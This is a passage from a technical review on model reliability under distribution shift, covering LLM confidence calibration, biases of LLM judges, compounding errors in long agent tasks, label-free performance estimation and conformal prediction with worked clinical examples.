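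Language models often fail to produce the right spread of numbers even when the prompt specifies it. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for random numbers from mathematical distributions. Training on some kinds of distribution typically reduced the error on others by a factor of two to four, although some models became worse at arithmetic. The study tested sampling rather than knowledge, but it suggests that writing a number with suitable uncertainty is a separate skill that ordinary training doesn't teach well.

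The intervals that language models give for their estimates are far too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

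More capable models gave better estimates and somewhat better intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23% of the true value, and its intervals contained the truth in 42.6% of cases. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 91% and 9.5%. Letting models reason for longer did not consistently help. With little room to reason, DeepSeek-Reasoner ran out of tokens and left 89% of the questions unanswered. Those it did answer were probably easier, so the rise in its median error from 5.9% to 24.2% with more reasoning may not mean it got worse. Newer models have appeared since the study, and their intervals may contain the truth more often.

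The errors also depended on the subject. The models' median estimate for proportions from an American health survey was 18%, while the true median was 40%. The models did well on rare conditions and poorly on common ones. Web search made the estimates worse overall in a small preliminary test. It more than doubled the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it seemed to help only the model that had done worst without it.

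*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that models hardly widen their intervals when asked for more certainty. The models answered estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, in powers of ten. The table shows the coverage of GPT-4o-mini's intervals.

| Requested coverage | Intervals written by the model | Intervals computed from token probabilities |
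|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The second method takes the model's probabilities for different powers of ten and includes the most likely powers until their total probability reaches the requested level. The model's probabilities therefore contained better information about its uncertainty than its written answers did. To explain this, Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that the model answers each time as if it had access to only a random slice of its own range of plausible values. If that slice holds 65% of the probability, even an interval that covers the whole slice will contain the truth only 65% of the time. The hypothesis fits the flat coverage in the table, but the models tested were small and are now old.

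Both studies restored roughly the intended coverage with conformal prediction, using questions with known answers to widen the intervals. Hobor and colleagues divided each calibration error by the width of its interval. If the chosen limit is four widths, an estimate of 30% with an interval of 27% to 33% gets a new interval of 6% to 54%. They had at most 30 calibration questions per model, setting and dataset, so 95% coverage required a limit as large as the largest of these scaled errors, and one extreme error could make every interval very wide. The new questions came from the same dataset as the calibration questions, so it is unclear whether a limit learned from personality questions would work for health questions. The errors differed between the two subjects, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

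### Models as judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, either by scoring each answer or by picking the better of two. If a change in the prompt raises the scores by one point, a report that used to get 6 out of 10 gets 7 and meets a pass mark of 7. A comparison of two reports would give the same result as before. Comparisons are therefore more reliable when an error affects both reports equally, but they can't show that both are bad. They can still be wrong when the error favours one report, for example because of its wording.

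Kim and Kang's study tests this, because they also gave the models answers and asked only for the probability that each was right. On average, the models gave the right answer a probability only 5.6 percentage points higher than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs they gave both answers the same probability, and in 22% they gave the wrong answer a higher one. If someone turned these probabilities into preferences and broke ties at random, the right answer would win only about 55% of the time.

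The models' scores depended more on wording than on correctness. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models scored the standard form 11.4 points higher than another correct form. They scored the wrong answer 1.9 points higher on average than that other correct form. They also scored their own wrong answers 4.4 points higher than another model's, even though the prompt didn't say which model had written them. The models were small and graded each answer separately. Comparing answers directly would have avoided the many ties, but a preference for familiar wording could affect that method too.

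A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports models' confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the four numbers should add up to 100%. When the conversation presented the answer as the user's, the total was between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When it presented the answer as the model's own, the total was between 198% and 315%. An acceptance limit chosen for answers presented as the user's would let through many more answers when they are presented as the model's own.

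### Small errors in long outputs

Suppose an agent must take 100 steps to review a patient's history, order tests and book appointments, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail. If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, the task succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). If a shift lowers the success rate of each step to 97%, a test of single steps would show a loss of only two percentage points, but the task would succeed only 5% of the time.

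The number of steps the agent can complete with a 50% chance of success falls from about 69 to about 23. This number is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so tripling a small error rate cuts it to about a third. Long tasks can therefore reveal deterioration that is hard to see in short answers.

The same arithmetic applies to a written report with 100 statements, but the harm may differ. The average number of false statements rises from one to three, while the share of flawless reports falls from 37% to 5%. The average is the better guide to the extra work for a doctor who checks every statement anyway, but the share of flawless reports matters more if one false statement could lead to the wrong operation.

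The figures of 37% and 5% assume that errors are independent. If an agent instead makes no errors on 90% of tasks and gets each step wrong 10% of the time on the rest, its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 90% of the tasks. The success rate of single steps is therefore not enough to predict how often long tasks succeed. Measuring that requires running whole tasks, preferably several times each, as in the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues.

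### When an error changes what comes next

Errors can also make further errors more likely. If the agent opens the wrong patient's record at step 3, every later step uses the wrong history. The mistake also causes a distribution shift, because the agent's training examples probably contained few cases where someone opened the wrong record and carried on.

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying recorded examples from an expert. Ross and Bagnell proved a well-known bound on how the model's errors accumulate. Suppose the model departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the model's expected total loss is then at most the expert's plus T²ε. This is because the first departure can happen at any of the T steps, with probability at most ε at each. Afterwards the model may be in unfamiliar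 situations and get everything wrong, which adds at most T to the loss.

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound on the average number of wrong steps is 10. If every step after the first error is also wrong, the average is 4.9, compared with 0.1 if errors had no effect on later steps. Under the same assumption, a 10-step task has an average of 0.055 wrong steps, so a task ten times as long has about 90 times as many.

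The bound describes the worst case, and later results give a smaller one by assuming that the model can recover. If each error leads to at most u wrong steps before the model is back on course, and the error rate stays at ε in the situations the model itself reaches, then the expected number of wrong steps is at most uεT, which grows in proportion to the length rather than its square. With u = 5, the agent in the example would take at most 0.5 wrong steps on average instead of 4.9. To achieve this, the training has to include the situations that the model's mistakes lead to and examples of how to recover from them.

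Language models first learn by predicting the next token of existing text, which is a form of imitation. During this training, the model always predicts from the original text, but in use it predicts increasingly from text it wrote itself. Reinforcement learning, such as that of Finlay and colleagues, trains a model on its own answers, including their mistakes. The worst-case bound is therefore probably too pessimistic for models with a lot of this training, at least on tasks like those they trained on.

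A useful confidence estimate would let an agent judge whether it has enough information to act. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this in long conversations, using guessing games that gave the model one clue at a time. After each clue, the model named a city or an object, and the researchers measured its confidence. They fixed the clues in advance, so the model's mistakes couldn't affect later turns and the test doesn't cover compounding errors.

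In the city game, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was right 14.5% of the time. Its stated confidence was off by an average of 75 percentage points and tended to fall slightly as the clues accumulated. When confidence was measured by agreement among sampled answers instead, it was off by 38 points. The version with 70 billion parameters was more accurate, at 18.6%, but by this measure its confidence was off by 57 points, so it gave the same wrong answer more consistently.

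Asking whether the clues ruled out every other answer helped. The smaller model's probability of saying yes was off by 35 points, and it usually rose with each clue. That error is still large for an agent that must decide whether to keep asking questions or go ahead. These models date from 2024, and current ones may follow such conversations better.

### What checking and retrying can recover

Even an imperfect check after each step can prevent many long tasks from failing. An agent that gets 3% of its steps wrong completes about 5% of its 100-step tasks. If a check catches 90% of the errors, raises no false alarms and lets the agent retry the step once, the error rate per step falls to about 0.4%, from missed errors and failed retries. The agent then completes 68% of the tasks.

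Checking only the final result is much less efficient than checking each step. If the agent could always recognize a failed task and start again, it would have a 39% chance of completing the task within ten attempts, which might take almost 1,000 steps. With a check after each step, it needs about 103 steps.

These calculations assume that a second try is independent of the first, but an agent that misunderstands an instruction will probably misunderstand it again. Suppose half of its errors come from steps that it always gets wrong. Even with a perfect check and one retry per step, it would complete only 22% of the tasks, compared with 91% if all the errors were random. Fixing the remaining errors requires a different model, a person or new information. Distribution shift makes this worse if it mainly adds repeatable errors, such as those caused by an outdated guideline.

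The quality of the check matters just as much, and a model's own confidence is often a weak check. Kim and Kang's models stated an average confidence of 91% for their right answers and 81% for their wrong ones, so a rule that retried everything below 80% would miss many errors. Finlay and colleagues' smaller model, trained for this purpose, raised its confidence by an average of 5 points after working out a right answer to an unfamiliar kind of question and lowered it by 3.6 points after a wrong one. Agreement between two answers separates right from wrong better, but it also fails when both contain the same mistake.

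Checks that don't rely on the model's judgement avoid this weakness. Software can test whether a program runs, whether an appointment appears in the calendar or whether the patient's number in a report matches the scan. Such checks catch only some errors, and they must run before any irreversible step. An agent can rebook a missed appointment, but trying again doesn't help a patient who has already received the wrong drug.

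## Estimating the loss of reliability without labels

A clinic that installs the scan-reading model may wait months for confirmed diagnoses, and it may never learn what happened to the patients it sent home. Until then, it has only the scans and the model's outputs. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) notes that performance can be estimated without labels only with added constraints on the shift. Methods differ in the constraint they assume and the types of output they can handle.

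### Reweighting known errors

Suppose the model misreads 5% of easy scans and 30% of hard ones. At the source hospital, 80% of scans are easy, so the error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. At a new clinic, only half are easy, so the error rate rises to 17.5%, provided that the model's error rates on easy and hard scans stay the same.

Importance weighting makes the same calculation without sorting the scans by hand. It multiplies each source error by the density ratio w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x), which is how much more common that sort of scan is at the clinic:

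target error = average over source cases of w(x) × error.

Each weight is the share of such scans in the clinic divided by their share in the source data, so easy scans get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The method works with any loss, so it can be used for referrals, probabilities and lesion sizes. Developers often estimate the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, five in seven of the hard scans come from the clinic, and the ratio of five to two gives the weight of 2.5.

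Weighting makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 labelled source scans, the 200 hard ones determine most of the result. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 640, or 64% of the sample. The estimate of 17.5% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 labelled scans from the clinic. If only 2% of the source scans were hard, the effective sample size would fall to 8% of the sample.

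This problem is worse for numerical outputs than for decisions. A wrong decision on a hard scan adds 2.5/1,000, or 0.25 percentage points, to the estimated error rate. If one hard scan in 100 has a size error of 20 mm and every other scan has an error of 2 mm, the mean squared error at the clinic is about 6 mm². A source sample with 200 hard scans contains two of the large errors on average, but it could easily contain none or four, and the estimate would then be 4 or 8 mm². About 13% of such samples contain none, so they provide no evidence that the large errors exist.

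Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, prove guarantees only for bounded quantities, such as whether a decision is wrong, and not for squared errors that have no upper limit. They give the first proof that weights from logistic regression, a simple classifier, lead to a good estimate if both sets of inputs come from the same broad family of distributions. The number of cases they prove sufficient grows with the eighth power of the desired precision, so halving the tolerated error multiplies it by 256. Far fewer cases may be enough in practice, but no number is enough if the clinic has patients unlike any at the source hospital, because nothing is known about the model's errors on them.

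These weights apply under covariate shift. Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead of the input. If the prevalence of a disease falls from 10% to 1%, errors on ill patients get a weight of 0.1 and errors on healthy patients get a weight of 1.1. The new prevalence can be estimated from the model's outputs, for example with expectation maximization (EM). *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses such weights to estimate how well calibrated a model's probabilities are in the target conditions. Its method requires that every outcome in the target conditions also occurred in the source data.

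### Confidence and agreement

If a classifier is well calibrated at the clinic, its average confidence on the clinic's scans is another estimate of its accuracy there. The average probability of illness among the patients the clinic refers similarly estimates precision. If the clinic refers two patients with 35% and 14% probabilities of illness, it should expect 24.5% of such referrals to be ill.

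Models are often overconfident after a shift, so their average confidence tends to overstate their accuracy. One remedy, the difference of confidences, starts from the accuracy on source validation data and subtracts the fall in average confidence from that data to the target data. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), instead sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of validation cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The estimated accuracy on the target data is the share of target cases above the same cut-off.

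Suppose the model was right on 90% of its validation scans. Its average confidence across all the validation scans was 95%, and its confidence was above 70% on 90% of them. At the clinic, its average confidence is 88%, and its confidence is above 70% on 78% of the scans. The estimated accuracy at the clinic is then 88% using average confidence, 83% using the difference of confidences, and 78% using ATC. In Garg and colleagues' tests on images and text, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, the evidence that the source cut-off still works after a shift is empirical, and they acknowledge that it must fail under some shifts.

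Developers can estimate a model's error rate from decisions alone by training the same network twice from different random starting points and measuring the share of new cases on which the two models disagree. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes disagreement as a common tool for monitoring. But the estimate is right only if the models share a particular fraction of their mistakes. Suppose each model makes the wrong referral decision for 10% of patients. If half of those mistakes are the same, the models disagree on 10% of patients, which matches their true error rate. If all the mistakes are the same, the models never disagree and the estimated error is zero. If the mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18%.

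### External models for image classifiers

All these methods rely on models trained on the same source data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add an outside opinion from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from a broad collection. Their method, FRAP, works in three steps:

1. It rescales CLIP's probabilities with a temperature so that they resemble those of the classifier under test.
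2. It averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. It scores how well the classifier agrees with this average and applies a cut-off from validation data, as ATC does.

The researchers tested FRAP and seven earlier methods, two of them in two versions, on 18 shifted test sets. They used several network designs and stages of training. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points. COTT combines a cut-off with optimal transport, which matches two sets of data so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible.

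| Method | All 18 test sets | Handwritten digits | Damaged photographs (CIFAR-100) | New photographs (ImageNet) | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 21.3 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 2.0 | 21.4 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Disagreement | 14.9 | 25.1 | 16.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| ATC | 8.5 | 10.3 | 19.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
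| COTT | 6.7 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 8.8 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 12.4 | 11.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

No method was best everywhere. Estimates based on average confidence were off by 2 points on digits and 21 points on damaged photographs. FRAP's lead over COTT was negligible. Even an average error of 6.5 points is larger than the change a hospital would need to detect if its model's error rate rose from 10% to 15%.

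Most of FRAP's performance seems to come from the cut-off and the way it combines the predictions, rather than from the external model. When the researchers replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error was 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. Taking CLIP's answers as the truth gave an error of 10.3 points. With SigLIP, a similar external model, FRAP's error was 7.3 points, but a fixed temperature would have reduced it to 5.7. Li and colleagues note that the method depends on how well the external model generalizes, and a model trained on general photographs may be unreliable on images of lesions.

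### Accuracy on the line

Developers sometimes have results for several older models on labelled target data from the past, or from a similar clinic, and can use them to estimate a new model's accuracy in the target conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found that across many models and several image shifts, accuracy in the target conditions rises almost linearly with accuracy in the source conditions when both are on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If older models with source accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90% reached 60%, 67% and 74% at the clinic, a straight line on this scale predicts about 83% for a new model with 95% source accuracy.

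Fitting the line requires target labels to measure the accuracy of a few models. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek and colleagues (2022) found that when accuracy follows a line, the agreement between pairs of networks does too, with nearly the same slope and offset. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on the target data.

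Miller and colleagues found that this pattern was much weaker for some artificial kinds of image damage and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. On data like these slides, a model that does better at the source hospital may do no better elsewhere. A linear relation found on everyday photographs is therefore little evidence that one exists for the scan-reading model. Garg and colleagues add that the relation between accuracy and other statistics of unlabelled data can change with the type of shift, so a line fitted to blurred images may not hold for a new population.

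### Predicting the size of an error

A predicted lesion size, such as 14 mm, comes with no class probability, so confidence-based methods don't apply. Developers can instead train a second model to predict the main model's error, using labelled cases kept out of the main training, and average its predictions over the target inputs. If the sizes are off by 2 mm on easy scans and 5 mm on hard ones, the average error is 2.6 mm at the source hospital, where 20% of scans are hard, and 3.5 mm at the clinic, where 50% are. This method corrects for covariate shift, as weighting does, but avoids large weights. It works only if the second model predicts error accurately on the clinic's scans.

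*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses such a model to raise alarms. In its experiments, the researchers removed certain groups from the main model's training data so that it would do badly on them, then trained the error model on separate labelled data. This test is favourable because the separate data could reveal which groups the main model does badly on, whereas labelled scans from the old scanner contain no errors that only the new scanner causes.

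Disagreement within an ensemble is the other common replacement. If five networks estimate a lesion's size as 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 mm, the standard deviation is 1.6 mm, and a rise in the average standard deviation across lesions is a warning. But if a new scanner makes all five networks read 2 mm too high, the standard deviation stays the same.

Tests under shift give this method only partial support. In Lawal and colleagues' engineering data, ensembles' intervals tended to be wider where errors were larger, but they were too narrow overall. More disagreement is therefore a reasonable warning of larger errors, but the amount of disagreement is a poor estimate of the error in millimetres. Some tests don't check whether a signal matches the size of the error. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares monitoring signals with the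 true squared error of regression models under gradual covariate shift, after converting both to a standard scale. A signal can do well in this test by rising and falling with the error, even if it can't be used to tell an error of 2 mm from one of 5 mm.

Simpler models allow a more exact approach. *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (2022) proposes estimating the error for the particular inputs in the target data with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates outcomes from a fitted model. The paper concentrates on linear regression and classification.

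### When doctors test only some patients

Even the source hospital may know the outcome only for patients whose doctors ordered a follow-up test, and the model's errors on those patients can differ from its errors on the rest. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for this selection and for covariate shift together.

Let L be the loss on a source case, μ(x) the loss that an error model predicts, and π(x) the chance that a source patient like this one has a known outcome. Their estimate of the target loss is

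average of μ(x) over target cases + average of w(x) × (L − μ(x))/π(x) over source cases,

where source cases without a known outcome add zero to the second average. The first part predicts the loss at the clinic, and the second corrects the prediction with observed errors.

In the earlier example, suppose the error model correctly predicts a 5% error rate for easy scans but predicts 20% for hard ones, where the true rate is 30%. The first part of the estimate is then 12.5%. Among hard scans with known outcomes, the error rate is 10 points higher than predicted, which adds 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 5 points and gives the correct answer, 17.5%. If only a quarter of the hard scans have known outcomes, dividing by π(x) counts each of those scans four times.

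The combined estimate is also less sensitive to errors in the weights. If the weight for hard scans were 10% too low, it would fall to 17%, while weighting alone would give 16%. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the two parts, so it is small if both are roughly right. Ulichney and Coston prove this for any loss and derive confidence intervals for the estimate.

The proof needs four assumptions:

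- Among source patients with the same recorded data, having a known outcome is unrelated to what the outcome is.
- The shift is a covariate shift.
- Every sort of source patient has some chance of having a known outcome.
- The density ratio has an upper limit.

The first fails if doctors order tests because a patient looks ill in a way that the records don't capture. Neither the first nor the second can be tested with the available data.

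The researchers tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error, and gave older patients a higher risk. They then hid a growing share of the older patients' outcomes at the first hospital.

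The estimate that corrected for both covariate shift and selection had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting for covariate shift alone overstated the model's error, more so as selection grew stronger. Correcting for selection alone worked only where there was no shift. The combined estimate had a smaller advantage in typical total error, which also includes random scatter. On that measure, one of the simpler methods did about as well at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

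They also tested the method on real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them. For a marker of heart strain, the error measured at the source hospital was significantly below the new estimate for two of the three other hospitals. The true errors are unknown, so this shows that the correction makes a substantial difference, but not that the corrected estimate is accurate. The intensive-care tests all used yes-or-no outcomes, so they provide little evidence about how well the method works for lesion sizes, although the theory covers those too.

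### When the patients and the records change together

If the share of patients with no recorded symptoms doubles, the clinic may be seeing healthier people, or a software fault may be deleting records of symptoms. The model's errors would differ between these two cases even though its inputs look the same.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show the difference with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario customers listened less, and in another a simulated fault set the listening records of half the customers to zero. The researchers estimated the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into a number from 0 to 1. The table gives the average error of three estimates.

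| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting treats customers whose records show zero listening like customers in the old data who had stopped listening and were likely to leave. After the fault, however, many customers with zeros in their records are still active. Optimal transport matches each new record to an old one and copies its label, which is correct if only the records have changed. When the customers and the records both changed, each method did worse than assuming no change.

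Leest and colleagues instead reproduce the fault on old, labelled data. If the system's logs show that half the records are missing, they delete half the records in the old data too. They then reweight the old cases using inputs that the fault didn't affect, run the model and measure its errors. The next table gives the average error of the performance estimates, multiplied by 100, for models that predict churn (whether customers leave) and the logarithm of taxi trip duration. For trips, one unit is roughly 1% of the duration.

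| Method | Accuracy for churn, missing data | AUC for churn, missing data | Mean error for trips, missing data | Mean error for trips, changed codes or scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 13.5 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Importance weighting | 4.9 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 12.8 |
| Optimal transport | 6.3 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 12.3 | 14.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Reproduce the fault and reweight | 3.0 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

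Reweighting brought most of the improvement for churn, and reproducing the fault brought most of it for trips. Combining the two was usually best across the study's other datasets too. Faults in codes or scales did more visible harm to the numerical output. Repairing them changed churn accuracy by about one percentage point on average, but changed the mean error for trips by about 12% of the duration. The data and models also differed, so the type of output is only one possible reason.

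The researchers simulated the faults and assumed that they could be identified correctly from the logs. When they simulated four faults at once, identifying one gave better estimates than importance weighting on every measure, and identifying each additional fault improved the estimates further. A hospital could use the method for a known problem, such as missing entries in patient records, but not for a fault that can't be identified from its logs.

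### Changes that leave no trace

None of these methods can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs and outputs unchanged. Suppose 6% of scans show a nodule between 6 and 8 mm, and the model was right about all of them until the revised guideline described earlier made them negative. Its error rate then rises from 10% to 16%. But the scans haven't changed, so every density ratio is still 1. The model's confidence, the agreement within its ensemble and the error model's predictions are also unchanged, so every estimate stays the same.

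Ulichney and Coston simulated a growing change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and all the estimates they compared, including their own, became increasingly biased. Something similar may have happened in a 12-week customer churn example from Leest and colleagues, in which the true outcomes arrived after 37 days. The model's performance fell sharply in week 8, and their method did not detect the drop. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, but the cause is unknown.

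### How many labels are enough

A small random sample of target cases with confirmed outcomes can reveal such a change. The number of cases needed depends on the output and the measure. The table uses standard formulas for a 95% margin of error, with values similar to those in the earlier examples.

| Output | Measure and assumed value | Margin | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Error rate, 17.5% | 5 points | 220 patients |
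| Decision | Precision, 67% | 5 points | 340 flagged patients |
| Decision | Sensitivity, 90% | 5 points | 140 ill patients |
| Ranking | AUC, 0.90 | 0.05 | About 70 ill patients and many more healthy ones |
| Probability | Frequency of disease among patients given 50% | 5 points | 380 patients in that group |
| Number | Average error, with a standard deviation of 2.2 mm | 0.5 mm | 80 lesions |
| Number | Mean squared error, normally distributed errors | A quarter of its value | 120 lesions |
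| Number | Mean squared error, one error in 200 of 20 mm and the rest 2 mm | A quarter of its value | 1,300 lesions |
| Interval | Coverage, 90% | 5 points | 140 lesions |
| Action sequence | Success rate, 50% | 5 points | 380 whole tasks |

The main obstacle is often finding enough ill patients. To find 140 in a random sample, a clinic needs about 1,400 patients at 10% prevalence and 14,000 at 1%. Checking only the patients the model flagged takes fewer checks and is enough to estimate precision, but it doesn't reveal the ill patients the model missed. When the model estimates a size, a constant offset can be detected from a few cases, but rare large errors take many more to measure.

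Unlabelled cases can make an estimate from a small labelled sample more precise. Suppose a clinic confirms the diagnoses of 200 random patients and finds that 12% are ill. The model's average predicted probability of illness is 16% for these patients but 14% for all 10,000 at the clinic, so the sample probably contains too many ill patients by chance. Prediction-powered inference corrects for this by adding a multiple of the difference between the model's two averages to the sample's 12%. With a multiple of 0.8, the estimate is 12% + 0.8 × (14% − 16%) = 10.4%.

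*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to sensitivity, the false-positive rate and AUC, and adapts it to covariate shift between the labelled and unlabelled cases. In large samples, if the predictions are weighted well, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the labelled cases alone. For a simple average with many unlabelled cases, the paper's formula implies that a correlation of 0.7 between predictions and outcomes roughly halves the number of labels needed, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

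Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the labelled cases come from the target conditions. The method therefore still works after a guideline changes, as long as doctors label the sample by the new guideline. For lesion sizes, an error model could supply the predictions, but it would save few labels if it missed most of the large errors.

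## Statistical guarantees and abstention under shift

Conformal prediction adds an interval or a set of labels to each of a model's outputs, chosen to contain the truth at a fixed rate, such as 90%. It works with any model, but the guarantee fails if new cases differ from those used to choose the interval or set. Statisticians have developed corrections for most kinds of shift, but each needs extra information, wider intervals or both. A model can also abstain, withholding the outputs that are most likely to be wrong.

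### From past errors to an interval

Split conformal prediction uses cases with known outcomes that developers kept out of training. For lesion sizes and a 90% target, it has three steps:

1. Run the model on 99 held-out scans and record how far each estimate is from the true size.
2. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, for example 4 mm.
3. Add and subtract 4 mm for every new estimate, so an estimate of 14 mm gets an interval of 10 to 18 mm.

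Including the new scan, there are 100 errors. If nothing sets the new scan apart from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which are all at most 4 mm. In general, with n held-out cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the limit is the held-out error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. If this rank is above n, the interval has to be infinite, so a finite interval with a 90% target needs at least nine held-out cases.

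The argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that swapping an old case with the new one would not change their joint distribution. Independent cases from a single population meet this condition. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the resulting guarantee that coverage is at least 1 − α however bad the model is, though a bad model's intervals will be wide.

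The 90% is an average over patients and over possible sets of held-out scans. A particular set of 99 scans may happen to contain few large errors, which lowers coverage. Across sets of this size, coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 999 scans, this falls to about one point.

### From probabilities to a set of labels

When the output is a class, the method returns a set of labels. Suppose a model gives four diagnoses, A to D, probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses a version of the method in which each label's score is the total probability of all the more likely labels plus a random fraction of its own probability. If the fraction is one half, the scores are 0.30, 0.725, 0.90 and 0.975.

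Developers compute the score of the true label for each of the 99 held-out cases and again take the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.92, the new patient's set contains A, B and C. The random fraction keeps sets from being larger than necessary, but it can leave a set empty, so one variant always includes the most likely label.

With only two classes, the label set can be "disease", "no disease", both or neither, and a doctor can do little with "both". Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful when there are two classes, and label sets when there are many.

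### How a new mix of patients breaks the guarantee

Suppose the 4 mm limit misses the true size in 5.6% of easy scans and 50% of hard ones. At the source hospital, where 10% of scans are hard, it misses 10% overall, so coverage is 90%. At a clinic where half the scans are hard, it misses 27.8%, and coverage falls to 72%. The model's accuracy on each kind of scan is the same at both sites, but patients from the clinic are not exchangeable with the held-out patients.

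If the errors in both groups follow normal distributions centred on zero, the clinic needs intervals of ±7.6 mm to restore 90% coverage. These would miss the true value for 20% of the hard scans and almost none of the easy ones.

If staff can tell easy scans from hard ones beforehand, developers can calibrate each group separately, which gives ±3.4 mm for easy scans and ±9.8 mm for hard ones. Coverage is then 90% in each group, and so in any mix of the two, and the average interval at the clinic is narrower than ±7.6 mm. But each group needs its own held-out cases. If only 10 of the 99 scans are hard, the limit for hard scans is the largest of ten errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers *localized* methods, which avoid fixed groups by giving more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new one.

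### Weighting by density ratio

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each held-out error by its density ratio w, as importance weighting does. For a new scan x, held-out case i gets the weight

w(xᵢ) / (sum of w over all held-out cases + w(x)).

The new scan gets the weight w(x) divided by the same total, and its error is treated as infinite because the true error is unknown. The limit is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%. If the shift is a covariate shift and the density ratios are exact, coverage in the target conditions is at least 90%.

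In the example, w is 5 for hard scans and 0.56 for easy ones, so ten hard scans among the 99 carry about half the weight. A new hard scan has 4.8% of the total weight, including its own. If a patient's density ratio were more than a ninth of the held-out scans' total, that share would exceed 10% and the interval would be infinite, so someone unlike any patient at the source hospital gets no usable interval. This is presumably why the reweighted method in Lawal and colleagues' engineering tests withheld 85% of its answers.

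Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, here from 99 to about 36, so actual coverage can be further from 90% in either direction.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings, each with five input variables. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits.

| Intervals | Test data | Average coverage |
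|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true density ratios | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated density ratios | Shifted | 91.0% |

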